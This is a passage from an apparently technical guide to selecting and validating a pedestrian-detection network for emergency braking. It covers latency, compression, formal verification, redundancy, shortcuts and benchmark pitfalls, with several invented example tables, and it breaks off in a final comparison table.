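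A network that misses objects in fog or in a new town should be replaced with a different candidate or retrained, perhaps with more varied pre-training. Training on attacked images is the usual defence against attacks, but it lowered accuracy by eight points in Hesse and colleagues' comparison. That loss is hard to justify for a braking function unless the hazard analysis identifies attacks as a realistic threat.

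The team can add a check for unfamiliar inputs to any of the three candidates, but it may cause more misses, as SMIRK's check did. The team should therefore repeat the tests for late detections and false stops with the check switched on, and compare the candidates using those results.

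## Timing, compression, formal verification and redundancy

The miss rates measured so far hold in the car only if each answer arrives in time and the installed network gives the same answers as the tested one. Other programs share the car's computer and can delay the network's answers. Engineers also usually compress a network before installing it, which can change its answers.

### Average and worst-case time

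Latency is the time a network takes to turn an input into an answer. Mean latency is a poor guide for a braking system, so engineers also report tail latency, such as the 99th percentile, which 1% of images exceed. At ten images a second, that is one image every ten seconds on average. The worst-case execution time is the longest the program could take on the given hardware. Under objective IMP-01, EASA lists latency and worst-case execution time among the requirements an applicant should capture before implementation.

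Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed seven perception networks. The range is the slowest time minus the fastest:

| Network | Task | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Objects, one-stage | 173 ms | 57 ms |
| SSD MobileNetV2 | Objects, one-stage | 144 ms | 70 ms |
| Faster R-CNN | Objects, two-stage | 413 ms | 128 ms |
| Mask R-CNN | Objects, two-stage | 266 ms | 104 ms |
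| Deeplabv3 | Segmentation | 149 ms | 19 ms |
| LaneNet | Lanes | 82 ms | 282 ms |
| PINet | Lanes | 127 ms | 263 ms |

These networks are old and newer hardware is faster, but the pattern is still useful. LaneNet has the lowest mean, and more than 95% of its runs took less than 160 ms, but its slowest took about 340 ms. Deeplabv3 is slower on average but can't have exceeded 168 ms. If a system reserves processor time for the slowest run, it must reserve about twice as much for LaneNet as for Deeplabv3, and most of LaneNet's time will usually go unused.

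The slowest observed time is only a lower limit on the worst case. By the rule of three, the team would need three million images without a late answer, or 83 hours of driving, to show that fewer than one in a million is late. Analysing the hardware could give an upper limit, but this is difficult for graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks. EASA notes that its existing hardware guidance does not account for GPUs' complex interference and non-deterministic processing. A timer that discards late answers is a practical safeguard. The team can then count every late answer as a missed image, so the miss rate includes delays.

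### Why size is a poor guide to speed

The amount of computation a network performs depends on how often it uses each weight, as well as on how many weights it has. The convolutional layer with 36,864 weights from the earlier example performs about 369 million multiplications on a 100 × 100 grid because it reuses its weights at every position, while a fully connected layer with the same number of weights performs 36,864.

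Counting operations is better, but it leaves out the time needed to move data. The NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer that Liu and colleagues used, can perform at most 32 trillion operations a second and move at most 136.5 gigabytes a second to or from memory. To keep its processor busy, it must therefore do about 230 operations for every byte it moves. Suppose one layer needs 6.4 billion operations and moves 14 megabytes. The arithmetic takes at least 0.2 ms and the transfer at least 0.1 ms, so the layer takes about 0.2 ms if the two overlap perfectly. Another layer needs a quarter as many operations, 1.6 billion, but moves 82 megabytes. Its arithmetic takes 0.05 ms but its transfer takes 0.6 ms, so it takes three times as long as the first.

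Some designs also need more computation for busy scenes. Liu and colleagues ran three networks on city streets, residential streets and open roads. Faster R-CNN's and PINet's running times differed greatly between these settings, while YOLOv3's hardly changed. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector and has more regions to examine in a busy scene, whereas YOLOv3 does almost the same computation on every image. Still, the range of YOLOv3's times was 33% of their mean, close to Faster R-CNN's 31%, so other causes, such as competition for the processor, probably matter too.

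Even a one-stage detector can slow down in crowded scenes, because it has to compare more boxes to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and nearly 500,000 for 1,000. DETR-style detectors skip this step, which makes their timing steadier.

The invented figures below are for the team's trained candidates on 100,000 images, with the car's other programs running:

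| Candidate | Mean | 99th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 ms | 91 ms | 94 ms |
| B | 62 ms | 97 ms | 131 ms |
| B, at most 100 proposals | 58 ms | 84 ms | 93 ms |
| C | 24 ms | 27 ms | 33 ms |

B is faster than A on average but exceeds the 100 ms limit on crowded streets. Capping proposals at 100 keeps it within the limit, but the cap may discard the region that contains the pedestrian in front of the car, so the team has to repeat the miss tests on its most crowded drives.

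### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This cuts the memory for weights to a quarter and speeds up arithmetic on hardware that supports it. If the weights in a layer lie between −1 and 1, a simple scheme uses steps of 1/127, so a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.299. But if a single unusual weight stretches the range to ±10, the step grows to 0.079 and every weight between about −0.039 and 0.039 becomes zero.

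The values passed between layers, called activations, also need a range, which engineers often set by running sample images through the network. If all the samples show daylight, the compressed network may clip large values that occur only at night.

Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. Setting 90% of individual weights to zero makes the file smaller, but many processors still multiply by the zeros. Removing whole filters saves time more reliably. If a layer keeps 32 of its 64 input channels and 32 of its 64 filters, the number of weights falls from 36,864 to 9,216.

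Compression can damage some outputs while average accuracy stays almost the same. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers harmed some classes and unusual images far more than the overall accuracy suggested. More recently, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ARQ*, pointed out that quantisation methods often preserve accuracy but ignore robustness. They measure robustness with a system that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. If the network gives that answer with a probability of at least p, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result:

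R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.25 and compression lowers p from 0.99 to 0.90. The most frequent answer is the same, so accuracy does not change, but R falls from 0.58 to 0.32.

Their method, ARQ, chooses the number of bits for each layer to keep the average R high. With 20 layers and four options each for weights and activations, there are about 10²⁴ combinations, so ARQ searches by trial and reward. In tests on three convolutional classifiers and a small transformer, ARQ's networks were more accurate and more robust than those from competing methods, and many matched the uncompressed network with only 1.5% of its operations. If compression makes a network less robust, that is therefore a reason to try another compression method before rejecting the architecture.

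### Comparing the compressed candidates

EASA covers compression in two objectives. Under LM-06, the applicant documents any post-training optimisation that may affect the model's behaviour, such as pruning or quantisation, and assesses its effect. Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every later conversion or optimisation, validates its effect, and records the software and hardware needed to perform it. During implementation, EASA allows only optimisations that leave behaviour and performance unchanged within agreed tolerances. Any other optimisation returns to the learning stage, where the applicant treats it as a change to the model.

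The team should therefore compress A, B and C before the final comparison on the validation set. A large network may lose less accuracy than a small one, which could change the ranking. Quantisation also shifts the confidences, so each compressed candidate needs a new threshold and temperature. The limits on running time apply to the compressed networks too. If the team had timed the larger version of A only with 32-bit numbers, its running time of 180 ms would be a weak reason to reject it.

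These invented results show one candidate before and after quantisation:

| Group | Pedestrians | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children at night | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 1,970 | 38 | 34 |
| All | 2,000 | 40 | 42 |

After compression, the overall miss rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%, but misses among children at night quadruple. If the compressed network misses six more of these children and finds none that the original missed, the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is good reason to change the compression, especially if the team chose this group in advance.

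### What formal verification proves

Testing covers only the inputs tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a defined set, or finds an input for which it does not.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes x − 0.3 and another computes 0.7 − x, and both replace negative results with zero (ReLU). The output is their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 0.5, a tool can calculate the limits of each neuron. Both lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the tool can only conclude that the output is at most 0.6. The true output is always 0.4, but these limits ignore that one neuron falls as the other rises. The tool then splits the input range at 0.5. In each half, one neuron is at most 0.2 and the other at most 0.3, so the output is at most 0.5. Large networks have so many neurons that a tool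 may run out of time before it has made enough splits.

The best tools in the latest annual competition combine such limits with splitting, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Weights in each | Proven | Disproven | Undecided |
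|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNet for small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a tool succeeds depends on more than the network's size. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but its layers are simple, and some of its 18 tasks changed only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, but attention is harder to analyse. The organisers of that test had also removed the easy cases and replaced one type of layer with a simpler one. α,β-CROWN accepts convolutions, pooling and attention, whereas some competing tools accept only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU.

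The competition also included a detector based on YOLOv2, with a much smaller backbone and 52 × 52 pixel input images. The tools had to prove that at least one box would still identify the object with enough confidence after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This result is encouraging, but the network is much simpler than any of the team's candidates.

For images, such proofs usually cover only tiny changes to particular pictures. In the transformer test, each pixel could change by 1/255 of the brightness range. Such a proof doesn't cover fog, different clothing or a pedestrian in another picture. Nobody can yet write a formula that defines every image containing a pedestrian. In 2024, EASA considered formal methods promising for robustness but limited to local evaluations.

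Verification tools can also be wrong. In the transformer test, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The test was unlikely to expose a false proof because the organisers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results. A proof for the original network does not automatically apply to its 8-bit version.

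Statistical guarantees such as ARQ's R work for larger networks, but they require many noisy copies of each image. With 1,000 copies, even candidate C would need about 24 seconds per image if it processed them one at a time.

### When a small provable network is better

Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard case for formal verification. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. With so few inputs, engineers can state a property that must hold across a whole range of real situations, such as every encounter with a slow and distant aircraft. Early attempts at verification took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools proved or disproved all 186 properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The 47 disproven properties show that a small network can still be wrong, but engineers receive the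 exact input that causes each failure.

The networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how long an aircraft part will last are also good candidates for proof. Their requirements include monotonicity, which means, for example, that the estimate must move in the expected direction when a measurement changes. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks.

In both cases, a small network can do the job. For images, a team often has to give up accuracy to make a proof possible. Ladner and colleagues report results for two convolutional classifiers that their developer had trained to be easy to verify. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool proved that small changes cannot alter the answer:

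| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate, but the verification tool could prove less about it. It may also be more robust, because if all the undecided cases were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower network. A team that needs a proof would still choose the narrower network.

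The pedestrian team has no comparable reason to give up accuracy, since a proof about tiny brightness changes would not prevent many collisions. A small provable network would suit the braking decision better, because its inputs would be a few numbers such as distance and speed. A written rule might work as well and be even easier to check.

### What explanations can add

Explanation methods try to identify which parts of an input influenced an output. The team could cover a pedestrian's legs, the head and the background in turn and measure how far the confidence drops. If covering a zebra crossing lowers B's confidence more than covering the person does, B may miss people who cross elsewhere, and the team can look for such cases in its video. EASA also regards explainability during development as supporting the claim that a system has no unintended function.

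Such methods can reveal a weakness, but a sensible-looking picture does not prove that a network is sound. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced similar pictures even after random numbers had replaced the trained weights. The development team can repeat this check with any method it plans to use.

Explainability is therefore a reasonable tie-breaker between candidates with similar miss rates. It deserves more weight in medicine, where a doctor may have time to compare the explanation with the scan, than in an emergency stop, where nobody can read an explanation in the half second available.

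### Two architectures for redundancy

The carmaker could install two detectors and brake if either reports a pedestrian. If each misses 2% of people and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of cases. If the team observes 20 joint misses among 2,000 pedestrians, the rate is 1%, or 25 times as high. Each detector then misses half of the people the other misses, so adding the second halves the miss rate, whereas independent errors would have reduced it fifty-fold.

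B and C already showed this pattern in the earlier paired test. They had 26 joint misses, when about one would be expected if their misses were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem in ordinary software in 1986. They tested 27 versions of a program written by different people from the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

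Different architectures help less if they learn from the same data. In 2021, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers and found that the more their training methods differed, the less their errors overlapped. Different training data reduced the overlap more than different architectures did. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These findings are only indirect evidence for pedestrian detectors, but they are another reason to measure joint errors.

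Pre-training A, B and C on the same images makes the comparison of architectures fairer, but it may make any two of them less useful as a redundant pair, because they may make the same mistakes. The team should therefore also test pairs with different pre-training. Even then, both networks learn from the team's own annotations, so if the annotators overlooked people in dark corners, both may learn to ignore them.

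The best pair of detectors is not always the two that perform best individually. Suppose detector A misses 42 people, B misses 40 and C misses 52. If A shares 24 of its misses with B but only 15 with C, then A and C together miss 15 people, while A and B together miss 24, even though C is the weakest alone.

The team has to compare pairs at the same total false-alarm rate. If two detectors each produce 0.001 false alarms per image and few of these coincide, the pair produces nearly 0.002. Raising both thresholds to get back to 0.001 will cause some extra misses. Braking only when both detectors agree would reduce false alarms, but if each misses 2% of pedestrians and both miss the same 1%, the car would fail to brake for 3%.

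A and C could take up to 127 ms if run one after the other, so they would need separate processors to meet the 100 ms limit. For the same cost, the carmaker might instead install one larger network or improve the radar. Two camera networks receive the same image, taken through the same dirty windscreen, whereas radar can still detect an object in darkness or glare.

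## How a benchmark winner can hide weaknesses

Suppose B misses fewer pedestrians than C on fresh drives, after equal tuning and with enough encounters to rule out luck. The lead is then real, but only for roads, cameras and people like those in the recordings. B may rely on a cue that is missing in the next town, and two trained versions of B with the same score may behave quite differently there. Overfitting to a reused test set is a separate problem, because part of the measured lead would then disappear on new drives even under similar conditions.

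### Equal scores, different behaviour

Most photographs of birds have nature in the background, and most photographs of cars have streets. A network can label nearly all of them correctly from either the object's shape or the background, and nothing in the data indicates which it should use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) calls this missing information the underspecification gap. The engineers have to supply it, and the right choice depends on the task. Shape matters more for a bird in a street, while colour may matter more for a traffic sign.

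If nothing else determines which solution a network learns, its random starting weights do. Two training runs then reach different solutions that get the same score on held-out data from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training a network many times and changing only the random seed. They then compared how much the copies differed on ordinary images and on stress tests, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test set does not check.

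They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a much larger convolutional network, from one set of weights pre-trained on 300 million images. The stress tests were ImageNet pictures with the strongest artificial damage and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

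| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the results follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 copies lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. For ResNet-50, that is half a point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely helped predict its accuracy on damaged ones, because the correlations were weak and every 95% interval included zero. Extensive pre-training did not remove the problem. BiT had far better averages, but its copies differed more than twice as much as ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast.

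The retinal-imaging experiment is closer to a safety function. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, changing only the starting weights for fine-tuning. The copies' AUROC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but sampling error was unlikely to explain all of it (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that had checked one copy's calibration on its existing cameras could not rely on that check for a new type of camera.

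A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The copies' accuracy varied more than expected for one skin type (p = 0.03), but this was one of four such tests, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

Studies of random seeds on ordinary test images can miss most of this variation. Huang's 2026 experiments, for instance, found differences of at most 0.69 points between runs, smaller than the differences between the ResNet-50 copies on three of the four kinds of damage. A model that is stable under one kind of shift may also not be stable under another. Corso and colleagues compared over 500 models on wildlife, satellite and tissue images, and found that accuracy under one shift was a worse predictor of accuracy under another than ordinary accuracy was.

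The team can expose underspecification by training each shortlisted candidate at least five times and comparing the copies at night, in rain and in a town excluded from training. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how much the copies vary, since the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. If the copies differ widely, the team can install the one that does best on the stress tests, usually without losing ordinary accuracy. It then needs to measure that copy on other drives, because choosing the best scorer again tends to overstate how good it is.

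### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that appears with the right answer in the data but has no necessary connection to it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could lead a network to classify any animal on grass as a cow.

In the bird example, the shortcut and the proper solution score equally well. In other cases the shortcut often scores better, and then tuning for accuracy makes the problem worse. Retraining with new seeds will not reveal the defect, because all the retrained models are likely to share it.

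*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses artificial data to show how a high benchmark score can hide a weakness. Shape identifies the correct class about 85% of the time, while colour agrees with the class with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. At p = 0.98, a normally trained model reached nearly 99% accuracy in training but 14% in the test, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85% in both. If a leaderboard's test data had the same colour pattern as the training data, the normally trained model would lead by about 14 points. Real cues seldom reverse so completely, and if colour merely stopped predicting the class, a model that relied on it alone would still be right half the time.

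A network can score well on a medical benchmark by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American sources. About 34% of the X-rays from one source were labelled as pneumonia, against 1% from the other, so ranking the X-rays by source alone gives an AUROC of 0.86. The network trained on both sources reached 0.93 on new X-rays from them but only 0.82 at a third hospital. Zech and colleagues also showed that a network could identify the source almost perfectly. Reliance on the source is therefore a likely explanation for much of the drop, although these results do not prove that the pneumonia network used it.

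A model's average accuracy on images from a new hospital can still hide poor performance on a large subset of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four X-ray collections to tell normal from abnormal images, and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on familiar data. On a subset of 55,000 images, or 77%, the correlation was −0.60, so models that scored better on familiar data tended to do worse on that subset.

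A small invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a new hospital has 1,000 patients:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 750 patients | 540 (72%) | 525 (70%) |
| Correct among the other 250 | 150 (60%) | 200 (80%) |
| Correct among all 1,000 | 690 (69%) | 725 (72.5%) |

Y wins overall but is worse for three-quarters of the patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for the subset of images that would make the correlation as negative as possible, so they might have found a pattern in noise. To guard against this, they checked the result on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about 40% of the tissue images from one hospital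 but only 6% of a set of sketches.

The search used the correct answers, so a hospital could not identify the affected patients in advance. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But one pleural label applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all images, so it identifies the group poorly. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. A correlation of −0.60 does not support that claim by itself, because a correlation describes a tendency across many models.

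Detectors use shortcuts too. In an experiment with trucks and buses, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between trucks and the colour white. The detector's mAP rose on test images with the same link, apparently because the detector relied more on colour. A pedestrian detector could similarly rely on zebra crossings. Changing the crossing while keeping the pedestrian the same would test for this.

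### Gains that stay with one dataset

A design can also suit the characteristics of one dataset without relying on a misleading cue. In 2021, Irtiza Hasan and colleagues trained pedestrian detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. On the second dataset, specialised detectors that had done very well on their original dataset performed worse than Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector with no adaptations for pedestrians. In a 2022 follow-up, Hasan and colleagues attributed this partly to design choices tailored to the original dataset, such as the preset reference boxes from which many detectors start.

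Suppose a detector's smallest reference box is 30 pixels high, which suits the benchmark's camera, but a child seen through a wider lens is only 18 pixels high. Even if the box is centred on the child and has the right proportions, the overlap is only (18/30)², or 0.36. Many training procedures treat a box with an overlap below 0.5 as background, so the detector learns little about people of that size.

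Hasan and colleagues also attributed poor cross-dataset results to the training data, so the architecture is not always the cause. Driving datasets contain similar streets and few crowds, and pre-training on more varied and crowded web images improved results on unfamiliar datasets.

Robinson and colleagues' complaint in 2025 about detectors too closely fitted to COCO suggests that newer designs may have a similar weakness.

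Corso and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alex Fang and colleagues, who tested general image classifiers with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of these datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better. On some, data augmentation helped when a better architecture did not.

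Simon Kornblith and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2019, finding that ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on other tasks after fine-tuning. The two results are probably compatible. Many of the datasets in the 2019 study were web photographs much like ImageNet's, and pre-training helped most on the datasets that resembled ImageNet. A leaderboard is a better guide when its images resemble the product's, and images from a camera behind a windscreen are quite unlike typical web photographs.

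The team can test its candidates on a public pedestrian dataset that was not used in their development. It should first make the labelling rules agree, because one dataset may count cyclists as pedestrians and another may not. If B's lead over C disappears on the new dataset, the team should check whether the cause is the size of the people, the camera or the crowding, and whether the same conditions occur on the carmaker's own roads.

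### The benchmark lottery

Many leaderboards average scores across several tasks, so the winner can depend on which tasks are chosen, even if every score is accurate. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues showed that choosing different tasks can considerably change how methods rank, in computer vision as well as in language and other fields.

These invented figures are the shares of pedestrians that A and B miss on six equally large test sets:

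| Test set | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| City by day | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Country road by day | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| City at night | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Rain | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Another country | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Crowds | 4.4% | 3.0% |

B has the lower average over all six sets, 3.42% against 3.47% for A. If a benchmark used only three of the sets, B would win with 11 of the 20 possible combinations and A with the other nine, so the winner would depend on which sets were chosen.

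The team should take its test sets from the operational design domain and the hazard analysis, and fix the list before it sees any results. Adding more test sets does not solve this problem, because someone still has to choose them. The team can check how much the list matters by leaving out each set in turn. Without the crowds, A would lead by 3.28% to 3.50%, so anyone who prefers B has to explain why crowds belong on the list.

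### Whether accuracy predicts performance elsewhere

Despite all these failures, more accurate models often do better on unfamiliar data as well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy after a distribution shift. After they transformed both accuracies with the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹, the points lay close to a straight line:

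Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect fit:

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| New images for CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| New images for ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Artificial fog on CIFAR-10 | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
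| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On several of these datasets, changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely away from it. In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, a was 0.7 and b was close to zero. With those values, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy would get 87.5% after the shift, and one with 97% would get 90.6%. Both lose accuracy, but the more accurate one stays ahead. In the 326-classifier study, more accurate networks also tended to be more robust to new domains.

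Miller and colleagues also reported clear exceptions. One was Camelyon17, where networks look for tumours in tissue images and are tested on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

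Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten pre-trained copies of one architecture and retrained only the last layer on Camelyon17, with different seeds and for one to ten epochs. For nearly every copy, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar hospitals rose. The pattern was much clearer when they trained sets of models together and penalized the models for relying on the same features as each other. They also found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

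Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because of how they selected models. When Teney's team kept only the normally trained models with ten epochs of training and plotted all ten copies together, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with nearly equal ordinary accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. Keeping only the models with the best ordinary accuracy has the same effect, because it removes the models that could have shown a trade-off.

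Teney and colleagues show that reversals happen, but acknowledge that they cannot say how often. The normally trained models differed little in ordinary accuracy, so an engineer might never notice the trend. In Waterbirds, one of the two datasets the paper discusses in most detail, researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, which makes the shortcut unusually strong.

### What separates the cases

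Miller and colleagues' theory helps explain the disagreement. In their simplified model, the examples of each class form a round cloud of points, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to be one that a particular model depends on, so the shift affects all the models in much the same way. The line no longer holds if the shift targets what certain models depend on. Removing a shortcut, for example, harms only the models that use it.

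In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion from an audit of widely used datasets. Most of the datasets still showed the line because their shifts did not make shortcuts a disadvantage. The line disappears when the shift meets the conditions they derive for exposing a model's reliance on shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural changes that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

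Their argument weakens the line as evidence that networks avoid shortcuts. It does not make the line useless, because many real shifts also leave the useful cues intact. Slightly worse light, for instance, does not change where pedestrians walk. The main cases, roughly in the order in which Teney and colleagues relate them to the size of the shift, are:

| What the shift does | Pattern across models | Use of ordinary accuracy |
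|---|---|---|
| Makes images harder but leaves the cues valid | Both accuracies rise together | Good for a first selection |
| Breaks some of several equally useful cues | Equal ordinary scores, widely different results | Cannot separate the leaders |
| Makes a cue misleading that raised the ordinary score | One accuracy falls as the other rises | Favours the wrong model |
| Leaves hardly any cue valid | All models do badly | None |

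One dataset cannot show which row applies, because all four begin with the same validation scores. More images from the same source don't help either, since they contain the same associations. An engineer who has only one dataset can therefore conclude which candidate is better under the recorded conditions, and can reasonably expect a large lead to survive a mild shift. A small lead is much less informative, even when the line holds. Suppose accuracy after the shift has a standard deviation of 10 points across many models, and R² is 0.98. The typical error of the line's prediction is then:

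10 × √(1 − 0.98) ≈ 1.4 points

If errors are independent and normally distributed, C will do better than B less than 1% of the time when the line predicts a 5-point lead for B, and about 40% of the time when it predicts a 0.5-point lead. The line is therefore more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing between the last two candidates.

The team can find out which pattern applies to its own candidates without much extra computing. Tuning has already produced 60 models, from 20 trials each for A, B and C. If the team excluded one town from the training data during tuning, it can score all 60 models on that town and plot those scores against their validation scores, with a separate plot for each candidate. It should include the weak trials and some models saved partway through training, because those are the ones that would reveal a trade-off.

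Unlabelled video from another town can provide a first warning. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of networks give the same answer before and after a shift. When the networks' accuracy after the shift was linearly related to their accuracy before it, agreement followed nearly the same line. When that relationship was weak for accuracy, it was also weak for agreement. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that predicting performance from agreement gives overestimates when the data contain shortcuts, probably because networks that share a shortcut also agree on wrong answers. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), methods for predicting performance after a shift also failed on groups with strong shortcuts, although several worked well on groups without them. A weak linear relationship for agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but a strong one does not show that a candidate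 will perform well after the shift.

### Stress tests before trusting a lead

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test. A stratified test compares groups within the ordinary test data, as the minimum scores for children and for night driving already do. A shifted test uses data from a different source. A contrastive test changes one thing in an image and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For the pedestrian detector, a short programme could be:

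| Test | Result that counts against the leader |
|---|---|
| Retrain each candidate five times and compare the copies at night and in rain | The leader's worst copy breaks a limit |
| Exclude one town, then another, from training | The lead disappears or reverses in the excluded towns |
| Run the candidates on an unused public pedestrian dataset | The leader misses many more people of a certain size or in certain settings |
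| Leave out each test set in turn from the average | A single set accounts for the whole lead |
| Edit suspected cues out of the images | The leader loses people whom it found before the edit |

The team should agree on these criteria before running the tests, and test each candidate at its normal threshold so that a change in false alarms does not hide a change in misses. In the excluded towns, it should also check the results for each group separately, because a town-wide average could hide a failure, as the average for the new hospital did.

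For the last test, the team could take 300 images of people on zebra crossings and replace the stripes with plain road. Suppose B then misses 24 people it had found and finds three it had missed, while C misses five it had found and finds four it had missed. Chance alone would very rarely produce B's result (p ≈ 0.00005 in the paired test), while C's is consistent with no effect. But the editing may leave traces that disturb B, so the team should also replace an equally large patch of road beside each person in the original images. If B again misses about 20 people it had found, it is probably reacting to the editing. If it misses only two or three, B depends on the stripes, and its lead may not hold where people cross without stripes.

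## Making the decision and recording it

After all these tests, the team has many figures for each candidate, and they rarely all favour the same one. The table gives a new set of invented results, measured after compression on the car's own computer:

| | Limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | none | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Near pedestrians missed | 2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
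| Pedestrians missed at night | 5% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
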